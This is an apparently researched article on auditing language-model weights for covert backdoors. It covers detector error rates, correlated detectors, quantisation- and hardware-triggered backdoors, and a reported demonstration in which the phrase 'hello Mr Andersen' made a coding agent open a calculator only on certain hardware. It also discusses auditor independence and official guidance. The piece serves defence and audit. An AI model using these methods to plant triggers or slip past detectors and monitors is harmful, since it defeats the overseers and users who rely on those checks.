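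Astra's result is even less certain where tampering is rare. It wrongly flagged one of 103 clean models, which is compatible with an actual false-positive rate between about 0.02 and 5.3 percent. If one model in 1,000 were tampered with, between 1.4 and 75 percent of Astra's flags would be correct. Both calculations hold the true-positive rates fixed, so the full uncertainty is greater.

If one in 1,000 models has been edited, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09 percent for half of its flags to be right. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would require testing it on about 3,300 clean models with no false alarms. Those models would also have to resemble the ones the company scans.

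True-positive rates don't necessarily carry over to other backdoors either. In a TrojAI test of language models whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time, the best detectors from four teams separated clean and tampered models perfectly. Reese and colleagues then tried those detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, though, weaker triggers barely affected most detectors. An insider may accept a backdoor that works only some of the time, particularly if the trigger can appear repeatedly.

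### When two tests rely on the same evidence

An auditor might hope to reduce false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree. If each wrongly flags 9.7 percent of clean models and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same model only 0.097 × 0.097, or 0.9 percent, of the time. But if both respond to the same trace, an innocent oddity that misleads one will often mislead the other. For two detectors with the same false-positive rate F and a correlation r between their errors, the rate at which both wrongly flag a clean model is

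F² + rF(1 − F).

The table applies this to two detectors, each with the classifier's error rates, when one model in ten has been tampered with. It assumes the same correlation for missed edits.

| Correlation between errors | Tampered, if both flag | Tampered, if both pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 51% | 1.0% |

If two tests have a correlation of 1, the second adds no information. Several of Microsoft's measurements are nearly this redundant. Three of the five examine the same neuron, the one with the longest down vector, so a clean model with one strange neuron could score highly on all three. An AI agent that inspects the same block may also notice that neuron.

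The TrojAI competition offers a larger test of combined detectors. In nine rounds, the average correlation between detectors' outputs ranged from about 0.68 to 0.87. Combining detectors helps less when they make the same mistakes, but these figures somewhat overstate that overlap. The models included both clean and tampered ones, so two good detectors will agree on many of them because both are right.

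Reese and colleagues combined the best detectors in two ways. One of the combinations beat every individual detector in all nine rounds on the first set of test models, but in only five rounds on a held-out set. In the round on question-answering models, one combination had an error score of 0.70 on the held-out set, compared with 0.40 for the best individual detector. Giving every model a 50 percent chance of having been tampered with would have scored 0.69. Reese and colleagues suggest that the combinations fitted quirks of the first set, and that using detectors with similar errors may have made this worse.

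In another analysis, combinations of detectors from several teams performed better than combinations from a single team. An auditor should likewise choose checks that use different evidence, such as a weight measurement and a trigger scan, then count how often both wrongly flag the same clean models. Even different methods can share false alarms, because some clean models have what TrojAI calls natural trojans. These are accidental shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, that someone can exploit much like a planted trigger.

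### Testing the model as it will run

A model can pass behavioural tests and later misbehave because the company runs it in another number format. In simple quantisation, each weight w becomes s × round(w/s), where s is the step size. With a step of 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore have the same quantised version, and some of them may behave well even if the quantised version misbehaves.

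Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, using models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. In their tests, a tampered model never confused friend and enemy at full precision, but after quantisation it swapped the two in up to 85 percent of cases. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to teach. The backdoor survived better with some quantisation methods and models than with others, and the number of bits alone didn't predict how well. A test in one four-bit format may therefore miss a backdoor that appears in another. An insider has an advantage because they may know which format the company will use.

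*ReQOR* (2026) describes a defence that compares a quantised model's internal computations on harmless text with those of the full-precision version, then repairs changes that quantisation introduced. The defender doesn't need to know the attack, but the full-precision version has to behave well, so the defence won't help if that version has a backdoor of its own.

Hardware can also affect the result. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its answer, and different processors group long sums differently. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, rounding removes each small number and the answer is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, the answer is 1.01. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran the same calculation on two NVIDIA processors. The exact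 answer is 1, but the A100 gave about 0.99999994 and the H100 about 0.9999990.

Such differences are normally harmless, but Möller and colleagues made image classifiers that labelled a chosen picture differently depending on the processor. The attack worked in more than 94 percent of attempts for nearly every pair of devices, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8 percent of their original performance. Each backdoor worked on only a few chosen pictures.

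*Weight2Shell*, a November 2026 report by the security company CertiK, describes a similar effect in a language model. A coding agent greeted with "hello Mr Andersen" opened the calculator when its model ran on a Mac, but replied politely when the model ran on an A100. The two weight files had the same SHA-256 digest. CertiK had found that the Mac's software turned some extremely small numbers into zero, while the A100 kept them. This is a single demonstration by a company that sells security services, but it shows that the result of a behavioural test on one machine may not hold on another.

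Comparing the weights with a clean original would still reveal that someone had changed them. For behavioural tests, the auditor needs the number format, software and type of processor that the company will use. If a service runs on several types of processor, the auditor should repeat the tests on each.

### Who should carry out the audit

An auditor must be independent of anyone who could have made the edit. People with write access to the weights shouldn't supply the trusted original, choose the tests or run the tools. If a company uses its own model to inspect checkpoints, an insider may be able to edit that model too. NIST, NSA and CISA include validating and securing monitors among their practices, and an AI auditor needs the same protection.

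An outside firm can be independent of the suspects and still depend on the company that pays it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. It also calls for new ways to pay auditors.

The same proposal defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. This matters for covert edits because an outside auditor may have only the company's word that the original is genuine.

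### What the published guidance recommends

Microsoft's November 2026 recommendations are unusually specific about edited weights. *Lazare, veni foras* advises model hubs and vendors to have AI agents inspect every model, to test agent platforms against backdoored models, and to show each model's provenance and audit status before download. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and again after each update. To limit the damage from a missed backdoor, companies should restrict agents' permissions and network access, run their code in isolation, and require a person to approve high-impact actions.

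Government guidance addresses some of the same issues more broadly. In March 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies in several other countries published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which gives advice on AI supply chains. dig.watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* reports that the guidance recommends trusted sources, integrity checks and registries of verified models. A list of changes to the guidance adds performance tests to verify that models behave as expected.

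Integrity checks and performance tests would probably miss a Lazarus backdoor planted before signing. Microsoft's comparison with the base model would detect it if the base model predated the edit.

It is widely agreed that agents' powers should be limited. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* describes advice from US and Australian agencies in May 2026 to start agents on lower-risk tasks and expand their use gradually. This approach also helps protect against an undetected edit, though the edit's trigger might not appear until the agent has more important work.

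Reese and colleagues recommend having models tested by a dedicated red team or a certification body for AI in critical systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes accrediting auditors and having a separate body oversee them. In October 2026, US agencies also recommended independent testing of frontier systems, but their guidance is voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

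*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For an audit of weights, the assumptions should include the checkpoint's digest, the number format, the software and the hardware. A new checkpoint then needs a new comparison, and a move to another processor needs new behavioural tests even if the weights haven't changed.
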